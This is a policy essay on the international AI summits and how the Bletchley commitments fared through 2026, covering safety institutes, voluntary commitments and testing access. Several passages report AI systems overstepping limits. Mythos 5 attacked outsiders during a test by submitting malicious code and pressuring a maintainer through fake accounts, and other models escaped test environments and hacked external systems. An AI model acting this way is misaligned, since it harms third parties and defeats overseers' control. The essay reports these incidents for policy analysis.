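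Ray gave an example of how safety and development overlap. A system that advises small farmers on crops and pests might be accurate on average but fail in unusual weather. A confident but wrong forecast could then ruin a farmer who would have been more careful with an uncertain one. Preventing this kind of harm takes good testing, even though the harm doesn't involve bioweapons or a model escaping human control.

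The Trusted AI Commons, which came out of India's summit, might help. It is a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, finding their weaknesses and reducing bias, mainly for countries that can't afford to develop their own. By February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it, but the United States had not. Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, an Indian think tank, argued that shared tests would be a real gain for a country like Nigeria or Tanzania that wanted to check whether a system it was buying was fair. She also warned that without a binding agreement to audit systems in use, the Commons might do little to make AI more trustworthy.

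Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who attended all four summits, made perhaps the strongest argument for the change. In the podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he described people in New Delhi discussing crop yields, public services and jobs. According to the programme's notes, he considered this a necessary part of building a safety agenda that the rest of the world could join, and didn't think it diluted the original one. He was also concerned about frontier risk, and said in the same interview that people still weren't taking loss of control seriously enough.

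The later summits brought in more governments. Twelve African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, four times as many as at Bletchley, although Nigeria and South Africa, which had both signed in Paris, are not on the list. This made the summits more legitimate, if legitimacy means that the countries affected by a technology have a say in how the world discusses it.

### Present harms and the companies

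Critics in 2023 also wanted more attention to the harm AI was already doing, and the record is much worse on that. The New Delhi declaration leaves out bias, privacy and human rights, which even the Bletchley signatories listed. The Paris statement is the broadest of the three, covering human rights, consumer protection, intellectual property and the effects of AI on work, but Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the summit itself included little discussion of current harms. The time taken away from catastrophic risk in Paris seems to have gone largely to investment.

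Amnesty International had signed the open letter against Bletchley, and the wider agenda did little to satisfy it. Its *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) pointed to facial recognition in India and to an automated system in the state of Telangana that had shut thousands of people out of welfare. Amnesty called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections for people's rights.

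Other critics objected to the companies' influence over the event. Apar Gupta, the founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the programme's 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Chief executives had their own round table, while labour leaders and human rights groups had no meeting of similar standing. Gupta published this the day before the summit opened, so it is evidence about the programme but not about what people said at the summit.

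Alanoca and Okolo welcomed the less Western agenda, but also reported that organisers had kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, complained that the summit had promoted rapid deployment while avoiding questions of limits, responsibilities and remedies.

Some civil society groups had a better experience. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) reported that the circle of participants had "expanded and diversified", and the organisation helped bring nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from what it calls the global majority to New Delhi. But its own contribution was two full-day events organised with a partner. The New Delhi summit was easier to attend than Bletchley, but access to the ministers and chief executives was apparently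 no easier to get.

Critics who call Bletchley too narrow are right about the guest list, and right that many governments had more urgent concerns than frontier risk. The later summits dealt with only some of what Bletchley had neglected. They paid more attention to developing countries' access to AI, but did very little for people AI had already harmed.

### Two tracks

In July 2026, the Oxford Martin School published an update to its memo on the summits, with 14 authors including Lucia Velasco and Yoshua Bengio. They were pleased that more countries were taking part, but worried that this could come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI. They proposed dividing the summit in two, an idea from the original memo. They also wanted a more permanent secretariat, coordination between hosts on their agendas, and extra technical meetings.

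In the original Oxford Martin School version, one track would make decisions about governing advanced AI. Its members would mainly be countries with significant AI capabilities and the major companies based in them. A second track, open to many more participants, would discuss advanced AI's effects on society and its uses in the public interest. Velasco defended the division in Transformer by asking why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. She said it wouldn't make sense to talk to every country about a new model that had shown signs of "rogue behavior" in a particular facility.

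A separate track for the leading AI powers would give people who think the Bletchley agreement broke down most of what they want. After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that a single summit on extreme risk, economic growth and social harms would produce weak results on all of them. He wanted a separate process for safety and security that would start with Britain and the United States and grow to include other allies, with countries such as Singapore helping to bring in China. He also thought the United States would be more likely to support a narrow agenda, because it wouldn't require broad regulation. The New Delhi summit gives little reason to expect that support, since the text the United States accepted there didn't mention risk, and the track would have little point without American participation.

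The proposal would do less for critics of Bletchley's guest list. The smaller track would make the decisions, and much like Bletchley, it would be a private meeting of a few governments and the largest companies. The AI Now Institute had already complained that the second day of each summit was usually a closed meeting with almost nobody from civil society present. Velasco's argument is a good reason to keep technical details of a dangerous model within a small group. It is a weaker reason to let that group decide how much risk is acceptable, because a serious accident could affect countries that had no part in the decision.

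Governments that came to New Delhi for computing power, training and investment might accept two tracks if the larger one delivered those things. Amnesty and the AI Now Institute want enforceable rules, which a series of informal summits cannot make.

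## Where the assessments part, and what the evidence shows

### Did the work change with the names?

Between February and December 2025, the UK institute, the US institute and the network all dropped "safety" from their names. If Bletchley's influence survives in its institutions, their testing should have continued much as before. If the agreement broke down, the institutes should also have lost interest in catastrophic risk. Critics who found the summit too narrow would expect work on bias and discrimination to be cut first.

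Britain changed its institute's name three days after the Paris summit. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been presented as national security. The center would be the companies' main contact in government for voluntary testing.

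In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa argued that the two governments were erasing the vocabulary and expertise of AI safety. She defined security as protection against outside threats and malicious people, and safety as covering every kind of risk, including unintended harm. On its public pages, the UK institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes. NIST had told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

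Rachovitsa also reported that the United States, which had helped lead the network's first joint test, took no part in the second or third. Britain helped lead both later tests. The other members rejected an American and British proposal to rename the network but agreed to a new name in December 2025. That name refers to measurement, evaluation and science, which make up most of the network's work.

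Rachovitsa is right about bias and fairness. The UK institute listed bias among its subjects in 2023, and the government ruled it out as a focus in 2025. So the renaming narrowed the institute in the way Bletchley's critics had complained about.

She was less right about loss of control, as an accident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people unconnected with the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The attack did no harm, but the institute called it a serious incident and has since tightened the security of its tests.

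To find out why the model had done this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers advised evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes nothing is real.

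Nobody had told the model to attack outsiders, so this investigation is safety research by Rachovitsa's definition. It also concerns what the Bletchley signatories called issues of control. Her statement that both institutes now dealt only with security was thus wrong about Britain by October 2026, even if it was right when she made it. One investigation after an embarrassing accident is weak evidence of the institute's priorities, but its directors wrote to the prime minister about the same subject a month later.

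The American record is more mixed. CAISI focuses on what the government calls "demonstrable risks", mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found them less capable than leading American models and much easier to misuse. By October 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). By then the White House wanted its own officials to check new models before any foreign government did.

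The US government still tests models, but it has become less willing to do so with other countries. American cooperation on testing, the purpose of the Bletchley testing statement, therefore seems to have suffered more than American testing. The government is also secretive about its methods. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing worry about how little the administration had disclosed of its AI security framework.

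### Do voluntary promises hold?

Supporters of the summits think publicity and regular meetings can make companies keep their promises, while sceptics expect companies to keep them only until doing so works against their interests.

The main test is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit and to hold back models with intolerable risks. A civil-society tracker found six fully compliant, four partly compliant and six not compliant. That is a poor result for promises with a public deadline. It is also much easier to check whether a company has published a policy than whether it would stop work on a profitable model.

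Since then, companies have had to decide whether to release dangerous models. Anthropic kept the first Mythos from the public in April 2026. The Seoul promises were meant to produce this kind of restraint, though the company cited its own fears as the reason, not an outside test. OpenAI released its Astra model in September after rating the model's cybersecurity capability "critical". That didn't necessarily break the Seoul promises, because a company can release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough, though the company itself judges whether they are.

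There is reason to doubt such judgements. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models left test environments, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

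The American response was another set of voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), during training and after release
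- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The accord goes further in some ways than the Seoul promises, which said less about who inside a company should answer for safety. But none of its four layers commits a company to holding back a model. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

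### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Five months after testing the first Mythos, the UK AI Security Institute had no access to the newest version, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) gives the launch date as 1 September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra the same week.

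Early reports presented this as Anthropic's choice. Ruberry wrote that the company had "declined to submit" the model, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier AI. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The British Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still collaborating closely with Anthropic and other companies.

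The US government had already shown that it could restrict access. In June it had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, because of concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was partly "Because they're American companies". The official also said the government wanted to make American systems secure before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic declined to comment.

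This makes it much less likely that Anthropic simply went back on its word. It isn't clear when the White House made its request, or whether Anthropic needed much persuading, but the company's announcement fits the official's account.

The White House gave way in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October, 17 days after a British official had confirmed the American request, Narayan announced that the institute would go on testing models before release. By then, however, Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks. Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

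The United States and Anthropic both backed the testing statement at Bletchley in 2023. Less than three years later, the US government asked Anthropic to keep a model from British testers, and the statement gave Britain no way to object. Britain regained access because the institute was useful enough, and the minister persistent enough, for US officials to change their minds. This gives some support to the view that a good institution can outlast a change in politics, but it is stronger evidence that the institute depends on American permission.

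A British law would have solved only part of the problem. Parliament could require companies to submit any model they want to sell in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. To get access to a model available only in the United States, Britain needs an agreement with the US government.

### Can governments still agree on the risk?

Britain put catastrophic risk back at the centre of international talks in November 2026, and its own institute was one of the main reasons. After Paris and New Delhi, it had seemed unlikely that any major government would do so soon.

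On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's director and research director, sent Prime Minister Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published the next day. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

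Their larger concern was that companies are handing AI development over to AI. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports two of their examples. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development. If models increasingly build their successors, people will have fewer chances to notice a fault before a model passes it on. The directors found no reliable evidence that today's techniques could keep more capable systems safe.

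This warning is stronger than the one in the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 the signatories said that catastrophic harm was possible and that they needed to understand it better. In 2026 a government body that had spent three years testing said that nobody knew how to prevent one of the main causes.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

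- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails are the main advance on the Declaration, which encouraged companies to be open but didn't call on them to report incidents or let anyone check their work. The Bletchley testing statement did cover outside evaluation, but China, India and Brazil did not back it. All three belong to the G20, as does Russia, which wasn't at Bletchley. None of the three African countries that signed the Declaration is a G20 member, although South Africa and the African Union are, so moving to the G20 would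 do little to satisfy critics of Bletchley's guest list.

The compact is still a proposal. The government has announced principles rather than rules, and hasn't said how anyone would enforce them. The UK institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, which should show whether the guardrails can become something an inspector could check.

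Britain also hasn't written the guardrails into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training such a model illegal. A lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) thought this overstated the law. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually face a civil claim. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept limits that Britain hasn't yet put on companies at home.

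### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration prefers self-regulation and rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi, but its accord with the companies overlaps with Burnham's guardrails. The companies agreed to monitor whether their models behave as intended and to bring in outside auditors, both of which Burnham wants. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that hack other systems, so the administration no longer treats concern about such risks as hand-wringing.

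The two governments disagree mainly about who should be in charge. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, while under the compact, governments and the public would also learn about the risks. The United States might accept international technical standards for auditors more easily than any duty to report to foreign governments.

China's likely response is harder to judge. It signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, so it has been a more consistent participant than the United States. It also has its own plans for international AI governance, including a world AI cooperation organisation it proposed in July 2025. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, lists China's ambitions as one obstacle to Burnham's plan, alongside American reservations, disagreements inside the British government and warnings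 from technology companies. China may like the idea of an agreement but not want Britain to lead it, or may object to foreign experts inspecting Chinese models.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. That seems right, because each country's companies can point to the other's as a reason not to slow down. Keeping the strongest models under American control may not solve the problem either, since Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

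Burnham's precedent is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to bring governments together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Those governments had just been through the same crisis, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act on AI before the worst has happened. A smaller "coalition of the willing" would be easier to assemble, but without the United States it would have little influence over the companies that build most of the leading models, and its experts could lose access to those models as suddenly as Britain's did in September.
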